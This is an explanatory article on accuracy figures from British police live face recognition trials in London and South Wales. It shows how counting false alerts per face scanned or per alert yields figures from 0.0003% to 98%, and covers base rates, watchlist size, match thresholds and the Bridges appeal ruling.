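# Accuracy figures in police face recognition trials, and what they teach about reporting AI safety tests

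## How face recognition errors are counted

In live face recognition, cameras film people in a public place while software compares each face, within seconds, with stored pictures of people the police want to find. London's Metropolitan Police first tried it at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and began using it operationally in February 2020, according to *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026). Zoë Garbett is a Green Party member of the London Assembly who wants the force to stop using the technology.

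Published error figures for police face recognition systems range from 98% down to 0.0003%. Much of the gap arises because critics and police tend to divide the same mistakes by different totals. Readers cannot tell what a percentage measures unless they know which total was used. Companies that build large AI models face similar choices about which total to use when they publish failure rates for their safeguards.

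### Oxford Circus, February 2020

On 27 February 2020 the Metropolitan Police mounted cameras on a van at Oxford Circus in central London and scanned about 8,600 faces against a watchlist of stored images of almost 7,300 people. The software raised eight alerts. Seven were wrong, according to official figures reported in *Facial recognition technology scans 13,200 people in London* (Dearden, 2020). Officers questioned five innocent people after wrong alerts. After the correct alert, they arrested a woman who had missed a court date in a case about a serious assault on an emergency worker.

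Big Brother Watch (2023), a British group that campaigns against the technology, calculated the error rate in two ways. The seven false alerts were 0.081% of the 8,600 faces and 87.5% of the eight alerts. Both figures are correct. The 0.081% is roughly the chance that an ordinary shopper walking past would set off a false alert, and the 87.5% is the chance that an officer looking at one of that day's alerts was looking at the wrong person.

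Newspaper readers at the time saw a different figure. Big Brother Watch (2020), in *Business Insider — 71% of facial recognition misidentifications resulted in police stopping + IDing innocent people*, said 86% of alerts were wrong, and Business Insider printed that figure beside its own count of seven wrong alerts in eight, or 87.5%. Police deployment records support the count. South West Londoner, in *Live facial recognition*, uses them to give 87.5% for all of 2020, which is also the Oxford Circus figure because the year's other deployments produced no alerts. Big Brother Watch did not show how it calculated 86%. That figure cannot have been a running total, because the group's later table lists 147 false alerts out of 158 between 2016 and that day, which is 93%. Six out of seven rounds to 86%, so perhaps somebody mistook the seven false alerts for the total number of alerts, but that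 is a guess. The group's 2023 page gives 87.5%.

Some reports also confused alerts with stops. The software wrongly flagged seven people, and officers stopped and questioned five of them. The technology news site Computing, in *Seven people wrongfully apprehended by Met Police during Oxford Circus facial recognition deployment*, described seven people as apprehended and five "further" people as stopped, which counts twelve people instead of seven. Counting stops gives two more percentages for the same day. Officers acted on five of the seven false alerts, or 71%. If the arrested woman was the only other person they stopped because of an alert, five of their six stops, or 83%, were mistaken.

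Including a day with no alerts lowers the rate of false alerts per face scanned but doesn't change the share of alerts that were wrong. On 11 February, the same force had scanned 4,600 faces at Stratford, in east London, and got no alerts. The two days together produced seven false alerts from 13,200 faces, or 0.053%, while the share of alerts that were wrong stayed at 87.5%. The Stratford shoppers count towards the rate per face because each of them could have set off a false alert, but since none did, they don't affect how far an officer could trust the alerts from the other day.

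### From a face to an alert

The software has to find a face in the video before it can try to match it. It discards faces that are too small, too unclear or turned too far from the camera, and operators can make this filter stricter or looser. A wanted person who walks behind someone taller may never give the camera a usable view, in which case the software has no face to compare and misses them.

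Next the software turns the face into a template, which Garbett describes as a set of numbers for the facial features. It compares this template with the template for every watchlist image and gives each pair a similarity score, which is higher for closer likenesses. At Oxford Circus, the software therefore made about 7,300 comparisons for each passer-by, and about 63 million over the whole deployment, even counting each face only once. Seven of those comparisons produced false alerts, or one in nine million. That is an extremely low error rate per comparison, but the deployment still produced seven false alerts and one correct one.

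Each product scores similarity on its own scale. The Japanese company NEC, which supplies the Metropolitan Police, ships its NeoFace software with a default threshold of 0.60, while a rival product from Corsight has run in some deployments at 55. These scores are not probabilities, so a NeoFace score of 0.75 does not mean a 75% chance that two pictures show the same person. The volunteers in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), a test by Britain's National Physical Laboratory, happened to include a pair of identical twins. Their pictures scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, as two pictures of one person normally do.

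The software then compares the passer-by's best score with the match threshold set by the police. If the score reaches the threshold, an officer receives an alert, compares the pictures and decides whether to speak to the person. If it does not, the Metropolitan Police promise in a leaflet that the system deletes the passer-by's biometric data immediately. At Oxford Circus, officers questioned people after five of the seven false alerts. They may have seen that the other two were wrong, or lost those people in the crowd, but the published counts do not show which.

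Retrospective face recognition makes the same kind of comparison afterwards, between a still picture and a database that testers call a gallery. The British police searches that Mansfield tested use no threshold. The software returns the closest images in order, whether or not the person is in the gallery, and somebody looks through them. A false alert rate has no useful meaning here, because every search returns a candidate. It makes more sense to measure whether the search returns the right person, and how far up the list.

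### The rates and who bears the errors

Testing standards first split searches into two groups, according to whether the person in front of the camera is on the watchlist. The standard rates are based on that split: the true positive identification rate (TPIR), the false positive identification rate (FPIR) and the false negative identification rate (FNIR).

| Rate | What it divides | Oxford Circus, 27 February 2020 |
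|---|---|---|
| False alert rate (FPIR) | False alerts by searches for people not on the list | 7 of about 8,600, or 0.08% |
| Detection rate (TPIR) | Correct matches by searches for people on the list | Unknown |
| Miss rate (FNIR) | One minus the detection rate | Unknown |
| Share of alerts that are wrong | False alerts by all alerts | 7 of 8, or 87.5% |
| Base rate | Listed people who pass by everyone who passes | Unknown |

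Strictly, the false alert rate is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned from people who are not on the watchlist. Police divide by all faces scanned, which makes no visible difference when only one passer-by in thousands is on the list.

False alerts mainly affect people who are not on the watchlist, and an officer may ask them for identification. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) notes that a false alert can also affect the person on the watchlist, by logging them as present at a place they never visited. False matches can be concentrated in a few people. At NeoFace's default threshold, seven of the roughly 400 volunteers in Mansfield's test accounted for all twelve false matches. Mansfield notes that biometric systems often have a few subjects who are more prone to false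 matches than others, so the same person could be questioned more than once.

A miss is less noticeable than a false alert, because the person on the watchlist walks on and the software deletes their template. Any harm falls on the people the police hoped to protect. The National Physical Laboratory judges that false alerts generally matter more than misses to the people scanned. That seems right for them, though the victim of a wanted man might rank the two differently.

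Because a miss leaves no record, the Oxford Circus column has three unknowns. If the arrested woman was the only listed person who passed, the detection rate that day was 100%. If ten listed people passed, it was 10%. The force's routine statistics don't show which rate is correct. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) has columns for true alerts, false alerts and a "False Alert Rate", but none for misses. To measure misses, testers use seeded volunteers, people with known identities who walk past the cameras a known number of times. The testers then compare the alerts they got with the alerts they should have got.

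Loose naming makes these error rates harder to follow. The "False Alert Rate" in the police record is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces seen. At Croydon, in south London, on 9 January 2026, there was one false alert among 7,720 faces, which was recorded as 0.01%. There were nine alerts that day, so 11% of the alerts were wrong. South West Londoner reported that the "rate of false alerts" had been 87.5% in 2020, but that figure is a share of alerts, not faces. Anyone who compared the 87.5% with the 0.01% as if they measured the same thing would conclude that the software had improved almost nine-thousandfold.

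A count of false alerts depends on someone deciding which alerts were false. Big Brother Watch reports that its observers have seen people trigger an alert and walk on without being stopped, and that police sometimes recorded such matches as true. The 2026 police record lists confirmed and unconfirmed alerts in separate columns, so readers can at least see how many depend on an officer's opinion.

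### The base rate

The base rate, the share of passers-by who really are on the watchlist, connects the two Oxford Circus percentages. Call it b, and let n people walk past the cameras. Then b×n of them are on the list, and the software correctly flags a fraction TPIR of those, giving b×n×TPIR correct alerts. The remaining (1−b)×n are not on the list, and a fraction FPIR of them set off false alerts. Divide the correct alerts by all the alerts, and n cancels:

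share of alerts that are correct = b×TPIR / (b×TPIR + (1−b)×FPIR)

This is a simple form of Bayes' theorem. For example, take a crowd of 10,000 and Mansfield's figures for NeoFace with a watchlist of 10,000 images: a detection rate of 89% and a false alert rate of 0.017%.

| Listed people in the crowd | Correct alerts expected | False alerts expected | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
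| 100 | 89 | 1.7 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.9 | 1.7 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.7 | 66% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 100% |

The software, its settings and its false alert rate are the same in every row. Only the people walking past differ. Big Brother Watch gives an example like the bottom row, but with a larger crowd. If police scan 100,000 people and get 17 false alerts and no true ones, the false alert rate is still 0.017%, even though every alert was wrong. The group presents this as a reason to distrust the police figure. But the table also gives a reason not to grade software by the share of its alerts that are wrong, since a force could cut that share from 66% to 2% by moving its van to a place with more wanted people.

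It can help to write the formula as a ratio:

false alerts per correct alert = (FPIR / TPIR) × ((1−b) / b)

The ratio of false alerts to true alerts is (FPIR / TPIR) × ((1−b) / b), where FPIR is the false alert rate, TPIR is the detection rate and b is the share of passers-by on the watchlist. The first factor depends on the software, its settings and its watchlist. The second depends only on the crowd, and equals 999 when one passer-by in a thousand is on the watchlist. In that crowd, the detection rate must be 999 times the false alert rate for true alerts to equal false ones.

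The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, sets a less demanding standard than this. According to the National Physical Laboratory, the College's guidance is that the false alert rate should be below 1 in 1,000 in most operations. The Oxford Circus rate, about 1 in 1,230, would have met that standard. In the example crowd with ten listed people, a system exactly at the limit would produce about ten false alerts for nine correct ones. The rule limits how many passers-by the software wrongly flags, but it doesn't assure an officer that a particular alert is more likely to be right than wrong.

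All the numbers in the table are averages, and a single deployment can differ widely from them. If 1.7 false alerts are expected and they occur independently, about 18% of such deployments would have none and about 9% would have four or more. At Oxford Circus, seven of the eight alerts were false, or 87.5%. One more correct alert would have lowered that figure to 78%, and one fewer would have raised it to 100%.

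### Longer watchlists

Every image on a watchlist is another chance for a stranger to match. Suppose a single comparison between two strangers goes wrong with probability p. A search against N images then goes wrong with probability 1−(1−p)^N, and as long as that is small it is very nearly N×p. So twice as many images means about twice as many false alerts. The National Physical Laboratory states the rule with T for the threshold and c for the factor by which the list grows:

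FPIR(cN, T) ≈ c × FPIR(N, T)

The rule fails when rates are large, since no rate can exceed 100%, and it assumes that the added images are much like the old ones. Adding images hardly changes the detection rate, because a listed person still matches their own picture as well as before. The only new risk is that someone else's picture scores higher.

If the watchlist in the example is ten times longer, the false alert rate rises from 0.017% to 0.17%. With ten listed people in the crowd, there are still 8.9 correct alerts but now 17 false ones, so the share of alerts that are wrong rises from 16% to 66%. The share is also 66% with the shorter list and one listed person in the crowd, because a tenfold rise in FPIR has almost exactly the same effect on the ratio above as a tenfold fall in b.

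This pessimistic case assumes that the police have added 90,000 pictures of people who never come near the cameras. If the crowd instead also contains ten times as many people on the list, the system raises 89 correct alerts and 17 false ones, and the share of alerts that are wrong returns to 16%. A force that published only that share could report no deterioration, even though 17 people would now face a wrong alert, compared with fewer than two before.

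Which version is closer to the truth depends on how a force chooses the names on its list. Garbett suspects that the Metropolitan Police mostly keeps adding people to a standing list, but a colleague of hers was told in 2023 that each list takes account of the purpose and location of the deployment. At Oxford Circus, the force searched against 7,292 people in February 2020 and 18,100 on 23 July 2026. By the scaling rule alone, that increase would multiply false alerts by about two and a half.

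A false alert rate therefore means little without the size of the list it belongs to. The 0.017% in the example was calculated using the rule: Mansfield measured 0.30% against 178,000 images and divided by 17.8 to get a rate for 10,000. The National Physical Laboratory later reported the same 89% and 0.017% for Corsight's software, but that 0.017% is for a list of 18,000 images. On lists of about 180,000, Corsight's rate was 0.17% and the other product's was 0.30%. Those rates are based on only seven and twelve false matches, so the difference may be due to chance, but the two 0.017% figures match only because they are for lists of different sizes.

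### Raising the threshold

Police can reduce false alerts by raising the threshold, but the system will then miss more correct matches. Two pictures of the same person usually score higher than pictures of two different people, but the ranges overlap. In Mansfield's tests on still photographs, the highest score between two different people, excluding twins, was 0.653. In thirteen of about 4,000 searches, the correct match scored lower than that, typically because of reflections in glasses or shadows over the eyes. A threshold above 0.653 would have missed those thirteen correct matches, and any lower threshold would have matched at least one pair of different people.

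The trade-off is steeper on street video, where people do not pose. Raising the NeoFace threshold from 0.56 to 0.64 lowered the detection rate from 94% to 79% and the false alert rate, against 178,000 images, from 1.15% to none observed. In the example crowd, with ten listed people and a watchlist of 10,000 images, the lower setting would give about nine correct alerts and six or seven false ones, while the higher setting would give about eight correct alerts and hardly any false ones. The test cannot show that the false alert rate is zero, because 4,000 walks without a false match are also consistent with a small rate. Mansfield puts it below 0.004%, or less than half a false alert in that crowd.

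The stricter setting wrongly flags roughly six fewer passers-by but misses one or two more listed people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who is on the list. It probably is for people wanted over shoplifting. If the police are looking for somebody planning an attack, they might accept many wrong stops to avoid one miss. A similarity score doesn't measure how serious a miss would be, so a force that leaves the threshold at the factory setting is relying on someone else's judgement about how to weigh the two errors.

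The results also depend on the filter that decides which faces to process. With NeoFace's threshold held at 0.60, loosening this filter raised the detection rate from 85% to 89% and the false alert rate on the full test list from 0.25% to 0.30%. Two testers could therefore honestly report different figures for the same product at the same threshold.

A single accuracy figure, meaning the share of people the system classifies correctly, can be higher with the cameras off than on. If the arrested woman was the only listed person at Oxford Circus, the software was right about 8,593 of 8,600 people, or 99.92%. Switching the cameras off and treating everybody as unlisted would have been right about 8,599 people, or 99.99%. The difference is six however many listed people really passed, because switching the cameras off loses one correct alert and avoids seven false ones. Quoting the detection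 rate and false alert rate together, with the threshold and the length of the watchlist, at least exposes this problem, because the detection rate is zero when the cameras are off. But an officer still needs the base rate to know how far to trust an alert, and in a street full of strangers that usually has to be a guess.

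## South Wales, 2017 to 2020: the "92% wrong" headline

South Wales Police tested live face recognition around the Champions League football final in Cardiff on 3 June 2017. No British force had tried it at a large sporting event before. The system, which used NEC's NeoFace software, ran for four days, with cameras on vans around the city and at fixed sites such as the railway station and the airport.

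The results became public in May 2018, after the magazine Wired made a freedom of information request and the force put its figures online. The software had raised 2,470 alerts, of which 173 were correct and 2,297 wrong. BBC News, in *2,000 wrongly matched with possible criminals at Champions League*, reported that 92% of the alerts were wrong, as did other outlets. The exact share is 92.996%, which rounds to 93%. Somebody probably cut off the decimals instead of rounding, and the error then carried over to the share of correct alerts. Hudson (2018), in *Facial recognition proves 'more than a match'*, wrote that only 8% of identifications had proved accurate, but 173 out of 2,470 is 7%.

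### How many faces the cameras scanned

A fan walking past the cameras would have cared more about the false alert rate, which can't be calculated without the number of faces scanned. The only large number in the coverage was the 170,000 people said to have come to Cardiff. If the cameras had scanned each of them once, 2,297 false alerts would be a rate of 1.35%. That is about 17 times the rate at Oxford Circus, with a watchlist about a sixth as long.

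The 170,000 figure came from a forecast made before the match, not from a count of faces, according to Davies, Innes and Dawson (2018) in *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition*. They put the number of people in the city that day at more than 310,000. The campaign group Privacy International nevertheless wrote, in *Facial recognition spreads in Wales despite 92% false positive rate*, that the cameras watched 170,000 people arrive. Many of those people may never have passed a camera, and others may have passed several over the four days. The force could not count scanned faces until November 2017, when it started using a counter called Flow, at first in one van at two rugby matches.

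The number scanned at the final is therefore unknown. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), a case about the same trial, the Court of Appeal gave an estimate of around 500,000 faces for all fifty or so deployments in 2017 and 2018. Even if the cameras had scanned all 500,000 at the final, which is implausible, the false alert rate would have been 0.46%, more than four times the College of Policing's limit of 1 in 1,000. To get below that limit, the cameras would have needed to scan about 2.3 million faces. The deployment was therefore poor on both measures, although its exact false alert rate is unknown.

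### The force's explanation

South Wales Police told the BBC that the wrong alerts occurred because other agencies, including UEFA and Interpol, had supplied "poor quality images" and because this was its first major use of the equipment. Meyer (2018) reports in *Police Tested Facial Recognition at a Major Sporting Event* that the force also blamed an old NEC algorithm, since replaced.

Good evidence supports the complaint about images. Davies and colleagues found that 15 people on the watchlist accounted for more than a quarter of all the alerts. For 13 of them, the force had not used a custody photograph, the standard picture that police take after an arrest. Many of the 15 were squinting, smiling or turning their heads. But partner agencies cannot have caused all the wrong alerts, because the force had also loaded pictures of its own staff to check the system, and these produced 367 alerts.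 Operators marked 196 of them as wrong and recorded no decision on another 157. Five of the staff pictures, all of the custody type, produced 44% of these alerts.

The force's public explanation left out the match threshold. NEC had recommended 0.55, and more than 1,600 of the alerts scored 0.57 or less, so a threshold of 0.58 would have removed over 60% of them. That could have spared hundreds of people a false alert, but the share of alerts that were wrong might still have been above 90%. Davies and colleagues saw no clear sign that alerts with higher scores at the final were more often correct, perhaps because so few were correct at all.

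The force also said that it had arrested nobody because of a false alert. Such a result depends more on the officers who check alerts than on the software, because officers who do their jobs can prevent wrongful arrests however many false alerts there are. Some false alerts did lead to stops. Operators told the evaluators that officers had stopped a woman in her early twenties in place of a woman of about 50, and that the younger woman was upset by the comparison. A man whom officers had wrongly stopped came back to the van to ask whether it would keep happening to him.

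### The 450 arrests

In its defence, the force also cited more than 450 arrests in nine months. The BBC reported this figure alongside the results from the final, without saying that the force had two different systems. Identity Week, in *Welsh police defend face recognition systems*, said that the arrests had taken place at the event.

The force's own wording was more careful. Its statement, which Statewatch reproduced in *92% false positive rate for police facial recognition system* (2018), credited the arrests to "Identify", its name for retrospective searches of around 450,000 custody photographs, rather than to "Locate", the live system. The dates also fit retrospective use, because officers could first request Identify searches in July 2017, the month after the final. South Wales Police repeated the claim in *Freedom of Information Request 584/18* (2018), again crediting Identify. In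 that reply, from August 2018, the force still said that the technology had been introduced "over nine months ago".

Davies and colleagues counted 18 arrests from live cameras between June 2017 and March 2018, only one of them at the final. The Herald reported 15 for roughly the same period, using figures that Big Brother Watch had obtained. By the force's account, none of the 450 arrests came from live cameras. Even if the force had included the 18 by mistake, they would make up only 4% of the total.

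The force's claim of "over 2,000 positive matches" from Identify is harder to accept. Officers had made 2,136 requests by March 2018, according to Davies and colleagues, and the software rejected about 68% of them because the picture quality was too low. Operators picked out a possible match in 440 cases. That number had risen to 675 by May, and a marketing page from the supplier, NEC Software Solutions, gives more than 800. The force may have counted requests as matches.

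Identify seemed to be the more useful system. Once the force had a newer algorithm, operators found a possible match for about seven in ten of the pictures the software could process. In 90% of those cases, the match was among the first ten of the 200 faces returned. But these figures reflect operators' opinions and don't measure how often the person was the suspect.

### The Cardiff University evaluation

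The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, funded the trial on the condition that it was independently evaluated. Davies and colleagues at Cardiff University carried out the evaluation between May 2017 and March 2018. They watched operators for more than 45 hours and compared the software's record of alerts with logbooks in which operators noted whether each match was right.

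The logbooks had gaps. For the final, the researchers counted 2,632 alerts, including those for police staff, and found 78 that operators had confirmed as correct. Subtracting the other events from the researchers' totals leaves 1,916 alerts marked wrong and 638 with no clear decision. The share that were wrong is 97% if the undecided alerts count as wrong and 96% if they are left out. It isn't clear why the force counted 173 correct alerts instead of 78. It may have settled some of the undecided cases later.

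The share of alerts that operators judged correct then rose, though not steadily. The later rows below leave out the pictures of police staff.

| Event | Algorithm | Threshold | Alerts | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champions League final, June 2017 | S17 (old) | 0.55 | 2,632 | 78 (3%) |
| Elvis festival, September 2017 | S17 | 0.60 | 18 | 11 (61%) |
| Boxing match, October 2017 | Mostly S17 | 0.57 | 60 | 5 (8%) |
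| Four rugby matches, autumn 2017 | M20 (new) | 0.57 | 91 | 13 (14%) |
| Three rugby matches, early 2018 | M20 | 0.59 | 48 | 22 (46%) |

Davies and colleagues attribute the rise from 3% to 46% to the new algorithm and to operators' growing familiarity with the settings. The table only weakly supports the first explanation, because the best result came from the old algorithm. At the Elvis festival, the force had raised the threshold and dropped the poor pictures, and the crowd was much smaller. It then lowered the threshold because there were so few alerts, and the share of alerts judged correct fell to 8%. Between the two sets of rugby matches, the force raised the threshold but kept the same algorithm, and the share more than tripled. Because there were so few alerts and different people walked past each time, it is hard to say how much any one change contributed.

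The best evidence for the new algorithm comes from the boxing match, where the force ran both versions on the same camera feeds. The new one raised alerts that the old one missed, and it kept finding faces for longer as the light faded. The researchers say it performed clearly better, but they could not compare the two systematically because officers kept moving the laptop.

The effect of watchlist size couldn't be isolated either. The lists ranged from about 440 people at one concert to 1,261 at one rugby match. By the scaling rule, cutting the list from about 1,200 at the final to 608 at the boxing match should have roughly halved the false alert rate. The number of alerts fell by 98%, so most of the drop must have come from other changes, including the smaller crowd and shorter deployment.

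Even the 46% is probably too low. Of the 22 alerts that operators judged correct at the last three rugby matches, seven led to stops in which officers found they had the wrong person. Counting those seven as errors brings the total to at least 29 wrong alerts out of 48, or 60%.

Combining all the events hides how the error rate changed. Big Brother Watch reported that 2,451 of the 2,685 alerts from live use in the ten months to March 2018 were wrong, or 91%. But 92% of all the alerts came from the Champions League final. Of the other 215 alerts, 154 were wrong, or 72%, which matches the BBC's report that accuracy had risen to 28% since the final.

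None of these figures shows how many wanted people the system missed. The pictures of police staff should have helped measure this, because the force could have known when those staff were near a camera, but operators stopped recording the matches reliably. So the researchers ran their own small trial at the rugby match against Italy in March 2018. Seven volunteers on the watchlist walked past the cameras more than 90 times in all, at different speeds and in hats, scarves and glasses. The software detected them on 76% of the walks.

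The researchers also give a figure of 81%, which leaves out the walks in which volunteers went straight towards the camera. They had expected those walks to be the easiest and could not explain why the software missed so many. Since a wanted person might well walk straight towards a camera, 76% is the fairer figure. The software missed one volunteer half the time. In his watchlist picture, he was blinking and trying not to laugh.

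ITV News reported the 76% as the "success rate in correctly identifying a person of interest" (*Study suggests police procedures 'need to change' for consistent facial recognition technology*, 2018). The 76% is a detection rate based on seven people, so it cannot be compared with the 3% from the final, which is a share of alerts.

### The Bridges case

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, took South Wales Police to court over two deployments at which he said the cameras had scanned him. At the first, in a shopping street in December 2017, the software raised ten alerts, two of them wrong. At the second, outside a defence exhibition in March 2018, it raised one alert, which was correct. So 20% of the alerts were wrong on the first day and none on the second, but eleven alerts are too few to show much about the software's accuracy.

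The High Court dismissed Bridges's claim on every ground in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2019). The following year the Court of Appeal reversed that decision on three of five grounds. Two concerned privacy and data protection, where the main problem was that the rules left officers too much choice about whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The third concerned the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider whether their policies might affect some groups worse than others. Bridges argued that the software might produce more false alerts for women and people from ethnic minorities, and that the force had not properly checked whether it did.

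The force relied on a statement from one of its officers, Dominic Edgell, who had reviewed live deployments after the final, up to June 2018. Of the 290 alerts, 208 (72%) were wrong. That is the same share as in the shorter period to March 2018, so there is no sign that the improvement at the early 2018 rugby matches lasted. Edgell also divided the alerts by sex.

| | Alerts | Correct | Wrong | Share of alerts that were wrong |
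|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |

Edgell explained that many of the false alerts for women involved just two people on the watchlist. Testers call such a person a "lamb", someone whose features are so generic that the software often matches them with others. Davies and colleagues had noticed something similar at the rugby matches, where one woman's watchlist picture produced ten false alerts. The explanation is plausible, and taking the picture off the list is an easy remedy, but it doesn't help the women the software had already flagged. On ethnicity, Edgell reported that 98% of the correct alerts and 98.5% of the wrong ones were for people he classed as "white north European", and he concluded that he had seen no bias.

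The Court of Appeal did not accept this as an answer, because Edgell knew only who had set off alerts, not who had walked past. The difference between 66% and 82% does not prove bias, since it could arise just because fewer women who were wanted passed the cameras. The false alert rate for each sex would be a better test, but it depends on the share of women in the crowd. If women were 40% of the people scanned, 84 false alerts for women and 124 for men would mean almost identical rates. If they were a quarter, the rate for women would be about twice the rate for men, and if they were half, it would be about a third lower. Nobody had counted the men and women in the rugby and boxing crowds, though these may well have been mostly male.

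The ethnicity figures have the same problem, and they are based on very few alerts. Edgell's percentages imply that only about five alerts were for people who were not "white north European". That is hard to reconcile with the count by Davies and colleagues, who found 17 people from ethnic minorities among the matches after the final, over a slightly shorter period.

The force's lawyer argued that the force could not have collected the missing information because the system deletes the data of people who do not match, as a privacy safeguard. The judges agreed, but said that the software might still be biased and needed testing. Testers can avoid this problem by using volunteers whose sex and ethnicity they know, as the National Physical Laboratory later did with NeoFace.

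Expert evidence did not settle whether NeoFace was biased. Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, said face recognition software can be less accurate for groups that are poorly represented in its training pictures. He could not say whether this was true of NeoFace because he had no access to its training data. Paul Roberts, who worked for NEC's British business, said the data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but that the details were commercially sensitive. Jain replied that this was not enough to rule out bias.

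The High Court had thought the equality complaint had "an air of unreality", partly because an officer checks every match before anyone acts on it. The appeal judges called it a serious issue of public concern and said that people also make mistakes when identifying faces, which is why judges warn juries about such evidence. They also did not think that running a trial excused the force, and said that a trial was, if anything, when it should be gathering this information.

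The Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the public sector equality duty because it had never tried to find out, either itself or through an independent test, whether the software had an unacceptable bias. The court did not rule that the software was biased. Its official summary says there was "no clear evidence" of bias, as one would expect when nobody had tested for it.

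## London's trials, 2016 to 2019: 98%, 81% and 0.1% from one programme

The Metropolitan Police held ten trials of live face recognition between August 2016 and February 2019, using NEC's NeoFace software, as South Wales Police did. In May 2018 Big Brother Watch said that 98% of the force's alerts were wrong. In July 2019 journalists reported an error figure of 81% from a University of Essex report. In its own evaluation, published with the National Physical Laboratory in February 2020, the force put false alerts at about 0.1% of faces.

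The choice of total explains only part of the gap. The 98% figure covers the first three trials and the 0.1% figure almost certainly covers the last four, so no alert counts towards both.

### Ten trials and ten correct matches

The trials were also police operations, in which the watchlists held people the police actually wanted and officers stopped and arrested people after alerts. The settings ranged from dense carnival crowds to ferry passengers filing past a camera at the Port of Hull. The table's watchlist and alert figures come from the University of Essex's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019). The correct-match figures come from the same report for the last six trials and from Big Brother Watch for the first four.

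| Trial | People on watchlist | Alerts | People correctly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notting Hill Carnival, August 2016 | 266 | 1 | 0 |
| Notting Hill Carnival, August 2017 | 528 | 96 | 1 |
| Remembrance Sunday, November 2017 | 42 | 7 | 1 |
| Port of Hull, June 2018 | 144 | 0 | 0 |
| Stratford, 28 June 2018 | 489 | 5 | 0 |
| Stratford, 26 July 2018 | 306 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 2,226 | 5 | 1 |
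| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 2,226 | 9 | 1 |
| Romford, 31 January 2019 | 2,401 | 10 | 3 |
| Romford, 14 February 2019 | 1,996 | 16 | 3 |
| All ten | | 150 | 10 |

Over all ten trials, 140 of 150 alerts (93%) were wrong or unconfirmed. Strictly, the count should be 139, because one man at Romford set off a second correct alert more than an hour after his first, and Big Brother Watch's table seems to count the second as false. The share still rounds to 93%.

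Some of the planners justified a longer watchlist several times by arguing that it would produce more matches. Fussey and Murray found no clear relationship between the two. A list of 528 people produced 96 alerts at the 2017 Carnival, while a list four times as long produced five on the first day in Soho. The crowds, the hours and the algorithm also changed, so this doesn't refute the scaling rule. NEC's newer M20 algorithm arrived some time in late 2017. Fussey and Murray say in one place that the force had it for Remembrance Sunday, but in another that the first three trials all used an older one.

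Longer watchlists coincided with more arrests. Officers stopped people after alerts on 27 occasions and made nine arrests, eight of them in the Soho and Romford trials. The 2020 police evaluation attributed much of the increase to the longer watchlists. That is plausible, since there were more wanted people to find, but the Romford trials also had better cameras.

However, one of the nine arrests followed a wrong match, and at least one of the ten correct matches didn't lead to an arrest. On the first day in Soho, the software matched a passer-by to the wrong person, but officers arrested the passer-by after a fingerprint check showed that they were wanted for something else. In Romford, the software correctly matched a man who was no longer wanted because the courts had already dealt with his case, and officers let him go.

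Other arrests at the trials had nothing to do with the cameras. At Stratford in summer 2018, police arrested two people after a separate knife detector found weapons on them, according to The Independent's *Facial recognition trial in London results in zero arrests, Metropolitan Police confirm*.

### Big Brother Watch's 98%

Big Brother Watch obtained the 98% figure through a freedom of information request, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police conducting final live facial recognition trials before full evaluation*. By May 2018, the Metropolitan Police had held three trials, which produced 104 alerts. Big Brother Watch's later table lists 102 of those alerts as false, or 98.1%.

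The 2017 Carnival accounts for 95 of those 102 false alerts. Without it, seven of the remaining eight alerts were false, or 88%. So the 98% figure fairly describes one weekend with an old algorithm, plus a handful of other alerts, but it gives little evidence about the software the force was using a year later.

Fussey and Murray describe the 98% as a national figure, but it matches only the London numbers. When the South Wales alerts up to March 2018 are added, 2,553 of 2,789 alerts were wrong, or 92%.

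In December 2018, according to Biometric Update, the group said the rate had risen to 100%. The group was probably counting only that year's trials, which until then had raised six alerts, all at Stratford and all false according to its table. Six alerts are too few to show that the software had got worse, because if nine in ten alerts were wrong on average, six in a row would be wrong about half the time. Adding the six to the earlier alerts gives 108 false alerts out of 110, which is still 98%.

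The 98% is also a poor guide to how many people officers stopped. Fussey and Murray counted 22 stops in the last six trials, so only five of the 27 stops can have happened in the first four, even though those trials raised 104 alerts. Two of those five people were correct matches. Officers must have rejected most of the other alerts or failed to find the people concerned. Alerts at the 2017 Carnival were almost worthless as evidence, and officers do not seem to have given them much weight.

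### The Essex count

Fussey and Murray watched the last six trials from start to finish, both on the street and in the control rooms where officers checked alerts. If a match looked credible, the control room officers radioed a description to colleagues outside, who tried to find the person and check their identity.

The software raised 46 alerts in these trials. Fussey and Murray left out four: three that came before the street officers were in place, and the repeat alert for the man in Romford. Of the remaining 42, officers rejected 16 as not credible and went looking for 26 people. They lost four in the crowd and stopped 22. Identity checks showed that the software had matched eight of the 22 correctly and 14 wrongly.

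| Stage | Total | Confirmed right | Confirmed wrong | Never checked | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 46 | 9 | 14 | 23 | 30% to 80% |
| Alerts counted | 42 | 8 | 14 | 20 | 33% to 81% |
| People officers looked for | 26 | 8 | 14 | 4 | 54% to 69% |
| People officers stopped | 22 | 8 | 14 | 0 | 64% |

The lower figure in each range assumes that every unchecked alert was right, and the higher figure assumes they were all wrong. Fussey and Murray wouldn't make either assumption. They reported that eight of 42 alerts, or 19%, were "verifiably correct", and added in a footnote that this did not mean the software had been correct only eight times.

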